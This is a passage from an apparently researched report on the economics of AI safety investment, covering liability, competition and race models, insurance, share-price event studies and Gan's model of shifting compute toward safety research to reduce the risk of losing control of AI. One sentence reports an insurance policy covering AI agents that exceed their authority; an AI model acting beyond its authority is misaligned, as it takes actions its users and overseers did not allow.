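Raising safety spending from 9 to 49 would cost the company 40 and cut its own expected loss by only 8, from 10 to 2, but it would cut society's loss by 200. Partial liability can still help a great deal. In the middle row, the company bears 900 of the 2,500 and spends enough to achieve more than nine tenths of the possible saving.

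The curve is an assumption, but the company would spend too little on safety under any curve where more spending buys more safety, as long as it can ignore part of the harm and nothing else pushes its spending up.

### One provider and several competing firms

Competition can push safety spending up. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* gives the example of travel agencies that all use one provider's model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, bears the loss of reputation or the penalty.

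The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to train on. Each agency then negotiates its own access fee with the provider. Next, each agency can add safety training with its own data, and finally the agencies decide how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, k is the amount of the agency's own safety data and n is the amount of the provider's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because they fit any one agency's work less closely. β sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate.

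Each agency adds data until the next item costs as much as it saves. If β is 1, data cost 1 per item and the provider does no extra training, each agency is in the same position as the company in the first row of the table and spends 9. The total is then 10, because the untrained model counts as 1. If the provider's data are worth 4 to each agency, each agency adds 6 and the total is still 10. The provider makes the chatbot safer only if its data are worth more than 10.

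A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. Those sales add to the agency's profit but not to the industry's, so agencies tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit. Suppose there are five agencies, and their products are halfway between unrelated and identical. By Tsoy's formulas, cutting one agency's costs raises its own profit 2.3 times as much as it raises the combined profit of all five. The agencies therefore train to 10, when about 6.5 would maximise their combined profit.

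Tsoy also compares the agencies' spending with the level that would maximise the total of profits and customers' gains from the product. Five agencies spend more than this only if their products are more than about 60 percent of the way to identical, and two agencies never do. The total leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, so spending above this level may still be worthwhile for people who would otherwise get bad advice.

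The provider may spend too little on safety data because, although a safer model lets it charge higher fees, bargaining gives it only part of what the agencies save. If it gets half, charges a flat subscription and ρ is one half, it collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would pay more as a group, but each negotiates alone after the provider has decided how much to collect. As long as the agencies are still adding their own data, they make up the shortfall, so the same level of safety costs more.

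A minimum safety standard for the finished chatbot has no effect if the agencies already exceed it. In the example, a minimum of 8 changes nothing, while a minimum of 15 raises safety to 15. The agencies then pay for more data, and they stop using the model if the minimum is too high. A moderate minimum for the provider's own training can raise the industry's profit because it corrects the provider's shortfall, but a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market.

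Tsoy studies smaller errors that more training data can reduce and leaves out catastrophic risk, which limits what the optimistic result can show. Travel agencies spend a lot on preventing bad advice from a model because they pay for the resulting losses, but they would not pay for most of the damage if the same model helped someone attack a power grid.

### How a weak rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies one provider and one specialist that adapts the provider's model, for example to medicine. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. The provider works on safety first, and the specialist adds to it. In the simplest case, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes.

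If the provider and the specialist split revenue equally and there is no rule, the provider raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it further to 0.5. Each earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.38, the provider can skip safety work, because the specialist still finds it worthwhile to meet the rule alone. The provider's profit rises to 0.19, the specialist's falls to about 0.05, and the product is about a quarter less safe than without the rule.

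How much the floor reduces safety depends on how the companies share revenue. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies agree on the split after the regulator announces a floor of 0.49, and safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The general result is that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some floor just below the unregulated level will reduce safety.

Regulating both companies can work much better. If the provider must bring the model's safety to 0.5 and the specialist must bring it to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. A promise between them would not achieve this, because once the provider had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, and the provider would regret having done its part. A company that asks for regulation may therefore want a way to make its business partners keep an agreement.

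Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which has simpler costs and no direct competition or bargaining among firms. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues' companies agree on shares before the provider does any safety work, so the provider keeps its share even if it does less. Tsoy's provider negotiates afterwards, when a less safe model would earn it a lower fee. A regulator would need to know which arrangement is more common before setting a low floor for specialists alone.

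### Competing for the lead

Safety work can cost a developer money and also make it lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus s is highest wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

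A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if its rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between them. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster, so at e = 1 losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε. The gain and loss balance when

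s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take every precaution.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For the two teams with e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. The leading team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, so a close race is very unsafe. Secrecy would reduce the danger in the model, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it can also prevent the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

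*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes into speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Beyond a certain number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

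Competition can lead a firm to build AGI that it would not build alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI has a 60 percent chance of going well, which is worth 100 to the winner, and a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 200. A firm on its own would expect to lose 20 by building it (60 − 80), so it would not. But if four rivals are racing and will take the same risks whatever the firm does, it expects to lose 80 by staying out and 68 by joining with a one-in-five chance of winning (12 − 80).

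Governments often reason the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. It also makes the race safer when there are few firms, because they spend enough of the extra on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm can also gain by committing to caution if rivals believe it and slow down in response, though just announcing the commitment would not be enough.

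*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience, the harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Making a company pay for all the harm it does would fix the problem in the worked example at the start of this section, but not remove the other two incentives. Faster safety research may not remove them either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms do, it can remain an equilibrium for both to race at full speed, meaning that neither gains by slowing alone.

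These models assume that a company gets ahead by skimping on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that this holds only if safety work adds less to speed than other spending does. Testing that catches a fault early could save time. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release products too early to gain a lead, or wait too long in order to learn from a rival's mistakes.

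There is some experimental evidence that competitive pressure can lead to unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Fear of falling behind contributed to their unsafe choices, which their taste for risk could not explain alone. The players were not running companies, and they had no regulators, customers or colleagues to answer to.

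### What insurers charge

An insurance premium is the closest thing to a market price for the risk that safety work removes. If an insurer lowers a company's premium by $30,000 a year after seeing its test results, the tests are worth at least that much to the company.

Public figures are scarce. AgentInsured (2026), an anonymous website and so a weak source, puts the cost of $5 million of AI liability cover at $15,000 to $45,000 a year, or 0.3 to 0.9 percent of the cover. The price depends on the buyer's industry, how independently its AI acts and how carefully the buyer manages it, so safety accounts for only part of the $30,000 difference.

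The biggest AI developers can't buy enough insurance at any price. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times, which would pay half a percent of a $10 billion claim. The head of Testudo, a specialist insurer, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

AI risk is hard to insure partly because many customers depend on the same few models, so one failure can affect all of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million in a typical year and rarely more than $20 million. If they all use one model that fails once a century, it will pay $1 billion in the year the model fails and nothing in the other 99. The average is the same, but the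 insurer must be able to pay $1 billion in a single year. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and judged this concentration to be the clearest new problem for insurers.

Many insurers are preparing to leave AI out of ordinary policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. As of July, the clauses' publisher did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose such exclusions, it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

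Insurers exclude risks that they can't estimate as well as large ones, so an exclusion doesn't show that a risk is large. But it makes safety work more valuable to the policyholder, which now has to pay for its own accidents. Ordinary cover may make safety work less valuable. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is in policies that neither include nor exclude it, and a careless user of AI probably pays much the same for such a policy as a careful one.

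Even specialist premiums may do little to reward safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expects insurers to price advanced AI by features that are easy to check, such as the size of the business and the industry it serves. A developer could then lower its premium by selling less, but making its model safer would reduce the premium only a little. The incentive to sell less could still help if competition leads developers to release models too widely.

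Insurance can also be worth having beyond its payout. Insurers often test an AI system before they cover it, so investors and regulators can treat a policy as evidence that an outsider has examined the system and is willing to lose money if it fails. Mondaq's *Insuring AI* argues that insurers' demands for testing records and audit trails can speed up the adoption of AI, because buyers trust a product that has passed. New products may test this claim. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that from January 2027 the insurer Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy covering AI agents that exceed their authority.

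Insurance could also discourage openness. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover a company's executives if staff had reported a safety problem internally. This would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to prefer that staff not put problems in writing.

### Bounties and customers' choices

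A bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a flaw. Its size shows the least the company thinks a report is worth. If a flaw has a 5 percent chance of costing a developer $1 million, learning about it is worth up to $50,000, less the cost of the repair. But if researchers will look for such flaws for $10,000, the developer has no reason to offer more. A criminal might pay the finder $200,000 for the same flaw. So a low bounty could mean that the flaw does little harm, that many people can find it, or that most of the harm would fall on others.

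Business customers show what safety is worth to them if they pay more for a safer model or leave an unsafe one. But two models rarely differ only in safety. If a bank pays $1.1 million for one model instead of $1 million for another, the extra $100,000 might be for accuracy, speed or a better contract. CNAS (2026), an American think tank that studies national security, observes that how AI companies choose to make money may increase or reduce their customers' demand for safety.

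Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that Google's AI search summaries invented a lawsuit against it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River blames this for $25 million in lost sales in 2024 and is seeking more than $110 million. Most of the Google users who read the summaries would never have noticed the mistake. Only the threat of a lawsuit gives Google a financial reason to prevent this kind of harm.

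### What share prices show

Economists can use an event study to estimate what an accident costs a company's owners. They predict how the share price would have moved without the news, usually from the movement of the market, and treat the difference between the actual and predicted movements as the effect. If shares in a company worth $10 billion fall 0.5 percent more than predicted, investors think the accident cost it $50 million. Work that cut the chance of such an accident by ten percentage points would then be worth $5 million to the owners.

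*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examines 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and finds that they lowered the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures cost the most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. Investors therefore seem to react more strongly to a product that doesn't work than to one that does harm.

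Other estimates show how unstable this method can be. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average loss of 21 percent, but it covered only five firms, and one firm in trouble for other reasons could account for much of that. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant loss across the market after correcting for wider price swings around such news and for the tendency of companies' shares to move together.

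A rival's share price can also distort the result. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) uses the example of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD, an industry index that includes AMD rises, and Intel's loss measured against that index looks larger than it was.

Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies dropped 5.1 percent in September 2026 after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI spoke in favour of slowing AI development. Shares in SoftBank, a large technology investor, fell by as much as 13.2 percent. OpenAI also ruled out a stock-market listing that year, which may have contributed to the falls. The companies affected mostly supply or finance AI developers, so their share prices are evidence of what a slowdown might cost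 suppliers, but they provide little evidence of what it would be worth to a developer.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for a longer-term effect in 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. Shen sorted AI news by type of risk and tested whether shares that respond to each type earn different returns. Only misinformation had a reliable effect. Shares that rose most with this news earned about half a percentage point a month more than those that rose least, after adjusting for other risks. The peaks in misinformation news mostly came from laws and government policy, so Shen thinks investors earned the extra return for bearing uncertainty about regulation. Shen could not get a usable measure of news about failures of AI systems themselves from the articles.

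### How far the market rewards safety

Markets plausibly reward safety. Businesses that lose customers after an accident have a reason to pay for safer AI, and in Tsoy's model they compete to offer it. Insurers want evidence of testing, and investors appear to mark down companies whose AI fails. AI-related lawsuits rose 137 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. A developer with a poor safety record could find it harder to sell to banks and hospitals, however capable its models were.

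Most of this evidence concerns failures that happen often and that customers, courts or insurers can trace to a particular company. Rare disasters are different, partly because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but its owners' expected loss is at most $500 million. Even if courts, insurers and investors all judged the risk correctly, the developer would have a financial reason to count only a twentieth of the harm.

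## Should extra compute for safety come from customers or from capability research?

A regulator that counted all the harm from an AI disaster would want more safety research than developers choose to do. Developers order most of their chips well in advance, so over the next few months an extra GPU-hour for safety has to come from customers, who lose a service they want, or from capability research, which then takes longer to produce better models for everybody.

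### What the next dollar of compute earns

Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Outsiders can see roughly how Anthropic divides the pool, which is evidence of what the company thinks each use is worth. They can't observe the shadow price of compute, meaning how much one more hour in the pool would add.

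Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Those customers brought in $16.29 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent on serving them. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most $640 million on free access to Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for research and internal use. If each additional dollar spent on serving customers also brought in $6.80, Anthropic could have earned another $3.4 billion in revenue by moving $500 million of compute from research to customers.

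The next dollar would probably bring in less than the average. Cloud companies that resell Claude keep a fee, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs at $3.2 billion. Subtracting those costs lowers the average to $5.50. The customers Anthropic can't serve may also bring in less than those it can. When the company ran short of compute, it limited free use and raised some prices, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. A free user brings in no money straight away, and a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee pays no more for an extra hour of use. But a business that pays by the token and can't get enough capacity might bring in close to the average.

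To sell much more, Anthropic would also have to cut its prices. Suppose its revenue grows with the square root of the compute that serves customers, as Gan assumes customers' benefit does. The next dollar spent on serving them then brings in $3.40, half the average. Revenue may grow more slowly than that. Gan cites Demirer and colleagues, who found that a 1 percent price cut raises short-run sales of language-model tokens by only a little more than 1 percent. If the increase is 1.1 percent, the next dollar spent on serving brings in about 60 cents.

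As a rough check, Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, while its spending on compute rose from $5.56 billion to the $9.9 billion reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Each extra dollar of compute came with $1.24 of extra revenue, compared with average revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter. The spending covers compute for every use, and part of the increase paid for more expensive chips rather than more chips. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

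### What the division implies about research

Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can supply, yet it keeps about two thirds of its compute for other purposes. If it could earn $3.40 by moving a dollar of compute to customers and chooses not to, it presumably expects at least $3.40 in benefit from spending that dollar on research. Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

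The price that Anthropic pays for extra compute gives another estimate of what compute is worth. The company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about half its compute bill, on short-term commitments. Anthropic says these cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Suppose they cost twice as much, so that an hour priced at $1 under a longer contract costs $2. Anthropic must then think the last hour it buys is worth at least $2. It says it is still short of compute, so the last hour may be worth more.

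These estimates assume that an hour of research takes an hour from customers, which isn't always true. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that in October 2025 Anthropic was training on some of a large group of Amazon chips in the evenings and pausing by day, when customers needed them. Research at night loses Anthropic few sales, so it doesn't show that the company values research above revenue. Some research also helps customers directly. Anthropic says a task costs about 40 percent less with its Opus 5.5 model than with Opus 5, because the newer model has a lower price and is more efficient.

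Even an accurate figure would measure only what research is worth to Anthropic. Suppose $2 of the $3.40 comes from customers Anthropic expects to win from rivals. Society gains little when they switch, because they would have had a similar service anyway. Gan suggests that a regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would take the chips for extra safety work from Anthropic's research, because Anthropic is already turning customers away. To find out when that holds for other developers, Gan compares what customers lose in each case.

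### A model of one laboratory

In Gan's model, a regulator decides how one laboratory divides its compute, aiming to minimize the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. At the start, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. The model runs from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months if the shares stay the same. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months. The regulator may not reduce service to customers by more than a set amount or delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months.

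Three equations describe progress and danger:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½√(s ÷ 0.05)]

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability, from 0 to 1. K is total compute, and x and s are the shares that go to capability and safety research. φ is how productive the current model makes capability research, and it rises tenfold over the period. S is safety knowledge, and σ is how much the laboratory gains each month at the starting safety share. Gan sets σ at 0.086. At that rate, the danger at any given capability halves about every eight months.

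The hazard is the chance of a catastrophe per month. Here h is the danger of running a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of building a stronger one. Slower research adds months of exposure to h but doesn't by itself change the total danger from k. It also gives safety researchers more time to reduce both.

Because of the square root in the capability equation, halving the research share cuts the pace to 71 percent, not 50. Gan calculates the delay with what the paper calls a research clock, which measures accumulated research instead of months. At a constant share of the growing pool, the laboratory's research capacity doubles every 12 months. A full-speed laboratory accumulates 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of research in the 18 months it takes to finish. A laboratory with half the research share has to run until 2^(t/12) − 1 reaches 1.83 ÷ 0.71, or 2.59, which takes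 22.1 months. Halving the share thus delays completion by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute did not grow.

### How much safety the lost service buys

On Gan's square-root curve, customers who hold a share i of compute instead of 45 percent lose 1 − √(i ÷ 0.45) of their benefit over the 18 months. If that loss can't exceed 11.5 percent, the square root must be at least 0.885, so customers must keep at least 35.2 percent of compute. Safety research can take the other 9.8 percentage points, which raises its share from 5 to 14.8 percent. Customers lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of their benefit because the least valuable uses are cut first.

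In Gan's model, nearly tripling the safety share speeds up safety learning by only 36 percent. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated chips, since a laboratory learns by studying the models it runs, and that the other half has diminishing returns. Even so, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

Putting more compute into safety early reduces the danger further without exceeding the cap. In the best twelve-stage plan Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and falls to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. The chance of catastrophe drops to 51 percent. Knowledge gained early reduces every later danger, and customers lose less early on because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. In a version with a starting risk of 25 percent, a similar plan reduces the risk to 14 percent.

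All of these plans leave capability research with its 50 percent, so every new model arrives on time.

### Which source is cheaper

Taking one percentage point of compute from capability research rather than from customers delays completion by 0.11 months, or about three days. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, and this outweighs the longer exposure to danger. A point taken from research therefore removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

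But customers also lose when research slows, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free once the laboratory no longer needs capability research. How much they lose from the delay depends on how many of those chips they could use. The table uses Gan's figures for one extra point of safety compute, with the figures for customers set to 100.

| Source of the extra point | Hazard removed | Service lost | Hazard removed per unit of service lost |
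|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 125 | 168 | 74 |
| Research, if customers can use none of them | 125 | 94 | 133 |

The better source depends on how much customers' share of compute will rise when the laboratory finishes. If it rises from 35.2 to 95 percent, their benefit jumps by 64 percent, because √(95 ÷ 35.2) is 1.64. Taking compute from research would delay that jump and lose more benefit than taking it from customers, so the extra compute should come from customers. If their share rises only to 45 percent, the jump is 13 percent, and taking compute from research loses less. The two losses are equal when the share rises to 63.5 percent, which is a 34 percent jump in benefit.

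It is unclear which case is more realistic. Anthropic's unmet demand suggests that customers would quickly take up spare chips. But Gan also notes that Anthropic has warned investors it could end up with chips poorly suited to its needs. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that slower third-quarter growth means demand for products such as Claude Code is nearing saturation.

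A real company might also keep doing capability research after the point where Gan's model ends. If customers' share of compute went back to 45 percent after completion, the best plan that changes the shares only once would delay completion by 9.6 months and cut the risk to 39 percent. Gan considers this gain spurious because it arises from the slowed laboratory eventually giving 93 percent of its compute to customers, while one that has finished gives them only 45 percent. A regulator that controls the shares after completion could give the chips to customers. The objection is weaker if the regulator's powers end at completion and the company then sets the shares.

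At the 11.5 percent cap, the source of the extra safety compute matters much less than its timing. Moving from constant shares to the twelve-stage plan lowers the risk by 6.7 percentage points. Letting that plan also cut capability research lowers it by a further 0.9 points if customers can't use the freed chips, and by almost nothing if they can.

The source matters more when the regulator wants more safety compute. If the cap on customers' lost benefit were 34.5 percent, also taking compute from research would lower the risk by 2 points in the case that favours customers as the source and by 7.8 points in the other case. Once the cap passes about 30 percent, research is the better source even if customers could use every freed chip. Customers would then have only 22 percent of compute, so losing another point would hurt them more than it did at the start.

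### Assumptions that change the answer

Gan tested the break-even customer share by changing one assumption at a time. Customers can hold at most about 95 percent of compute, because safety research keeps its share. If the break-even is above that, taking compute from capability research always loses less value than taking it from customers.

| Assumption | Break-even customer share | Cheaper source |
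|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | Depends on the freed chips |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Pace of research barely responds to compute (exponent 0.3) | 98.2% | Research |
| Pace of research is proportional to compute (exponent 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
| Extra service loses value faster (exponent 0.25) | 239.9% | Research |
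| Extra service loses value more slowly (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% | Customers |

Losing one percentage point of compute slows research less when research already has most of the compute, so the loss from taking compute from research is smaller. That loss is always smaller than the loss from taking compute from customers if research starts with more than about 64 percent, and always larger if research starts with less than about 42 percent. The loss from cutting research is also small when the pace of research depends only weakly on compute.

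The answer depends most on how quickly the value of extra service falls as customers get more of it, and the available evidence on this favors taking the compute from research. If prices reflect what the last unit is worth to buyers, the demand estimates that Gan cites imply an exponent near zero. At an exponent of 0.1, the break-even share is 59,989 percent, so taking compute from research gives up far less value. Those estimates describe the short run, though, and businesses may buy much more AI if they have time to redesign their work around cheaper AI.

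The answer also depends on how productive safety research is. If it is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the break-even share falls to 38 percent and customers are the better source even if they can't use the freed chips, because slowing a laboratory that learns little about safety mostly prolongs the danger. The initial probability of catastrophe doesn't affect the break-even share, because a higher probability increases the hazard removed by both sources in the same proportion.

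Gan's risk figures are much less secure. The 75 percent comes from an example worked out by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then chose σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent, a figure from the same example. Both figures are judgements, and no experiment supports the value of σ. If the pause cut the risk only to 50 percent, the best early safety spending would leave a 58 percent risk instead of 51.

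Gan also tried a quarter of the assumed productivity without changing the underlying dangers. The risk at full speed was then 98 percent, and a safety share of 14.5 percent reduced it to 97 percent. In that case, customers would give up about a tenth of their service to lower the risk by one percentage point.

### How developers divide their compute

The answer changes when research has more than about 64 percent of compute, so the shares that developers report matter. The estimates below are shares of compute spending. Gan cites the figures for OpenAI and for Anthropic in 2025. The figures for the two Chinese developers follow from Epoch AI's breakdowns of their spending, and the 2026 figure comes from Tom's Hardware.

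| Developer and period | Research share of compute |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 95% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | At least 66% |

Developers with few customers use nearly all their compute for research, so in Gan's model they should take the chips for extra safety work from research. But the share of compute that OpenAI uses for research fell by about a third in a single year, so a developer that relies on one year's accounts could soon be taking chips from the wrong source.

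Anthropic is close to the line, and which side it falls on depends on how research compute is counted. Gan counts all compute not used to serve paying customers as research, which puts research at 73 percent or more of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, and concludes that the company's extra safety compute should come from research. Gan acknowledges that this figure includes free users. Leaving them out gives the 66 percent in the table, which still includes safety research and staff use of Claude. Anthropic reported that safety research took 6 percent of research compute in one week in July. If that share holds for the whole period, excluding safety research lowers the figure to 62 percent.

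Anthropic's accounts may also leave out some of the compute that serves Claude's customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that counting the chips on which cloud companies run Claude for their own customers would raise Anthropic's total compute by about 25 percent. If the accounts leave those chips out and the ratio still held in 2026, capability research had only about 50 percent of the compute, the same share as in Gan's baseline. Which source is cheaper would then depend again on how many of the freed chips customers could use.

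Google and Meta could also take chips for safety from their other businesses. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and that in mid-2025 outside estimates put about half of Meta's into the systems that choose advertisements and posts. Moving chips from advertising to safety would not delay new models or take chatbots away from users, though it would cost Meta revenue. Gan's model leaves out such uses because it describes a laboratory that only builds and sells AI models.

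### Safety research that also makes models more capable

A regulator may have to set the shares of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan lists 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is unproductive, in others its lessons partly stop applying to stronger models, and in three it also advances capability. For each possibility, Gan compares the risk under the regulator's one fixed set of shares with the risk under the best shares for that possibility.

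In the ten possibilities where safety research doesn't advance capability, the fixed shares raise the risk by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the best shares. The best shares hardly change with the productivity of safety research, because the regulator uses up the same allowance of lost service in each case. When safety research advances capability, the fixed shares can leave the risk 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary at the 11.5 percent cap.

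The spillover reduces what customers lose to safety research. Gan assumes that an hour of safety research advances capability a fifth as much as an hour of capability research. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent would then speed up capability research by about 2 percent, and the laboratory would finish about six days early. Customers would get the better models and the freed chips sooner, partly making up for the service they lost. The regulator could therefore take more compute from them for safety without exceeding the cap. If the regulator doesn't know about the spillover, it sets the safety share too low.

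Learning whether the spillover exists would remove all 5.9 points, but learning whether safety research is weak would remove none. In this comparison, Gan assumes both kinds of information are free and perfectly accurate. Neither is likely to be, because developers can relabel capability research as safety work.

### Rivals, revenue and buying more chips

Gan's model has a regulator that controls one laboratory, and it represents competition from rivals as a 12-month limit on delay. None of the plans without the spurious gain delays any stage of progress by more than 5.5 months, so the limit never affects the results. But a competitor may be only a few months behind, so a developer that slows its research could lose its lead. Taking the chips from customers avoids that problem. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic does not intend to slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry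 does too.

Taking chips from customers costs a company revenue. In the first half of 2026, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's compute cost about $875 million. Taking that much from paying customers would have cut the compute serving them by more than a third. If revenue follows the square-root curve, the company would have lost about $3.3 billion in six months. Taking it from research and internal use would have cut the compute for that work by no more than 15 percent and lost little revenue at first.

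Gan measures services instead of money and assumes that the laboratory's supply of chips grows at the same rate regardless of its revenue. For a real developer, lost revenue could mean fewer chips later. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute. Amodei has said that misjudging demand growth by a year could bankrupt the company.

A developer could also buy the extra compute, and its shareholders would bear the cost. In the third quarter, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's compute bill was about $970 million, and the same capacity would cost more at short-term prices. Anthropic's adjusted operating income that quarter, which excludes costs such as stock given to employees, was $2.5 billion. It could therefore have paid for this much safety research without taking chips from its customers or its capability researchers.

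Buying more chips helps society less when they are scarce. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30 percent during the year, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. When Anthropic rents a scarce GPU-hour for safety research, another company can't rent it, and that company's customers or research lose out.

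## What happens when regulators tie rules to a price or a quantity?

A regulator that wants more safety research can change what the research costs developers or tell them how much to do. Taxes, subsidies and liability for accidents work through price, as would the royalty India has considered for training data, and developers decide how to respond. Caps, legal thresholds and minimum shares of compute fix a quantity, and developers bear whatever it costs to comply. A regulator that knew every cost and benefit could get the same result either way. In practice its estimates will be wrong, so a price may lead to more or less safety research than the regulator intended, and a required quantity may cost developers more or less than it expected.

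### When a wrong estimate does less harm

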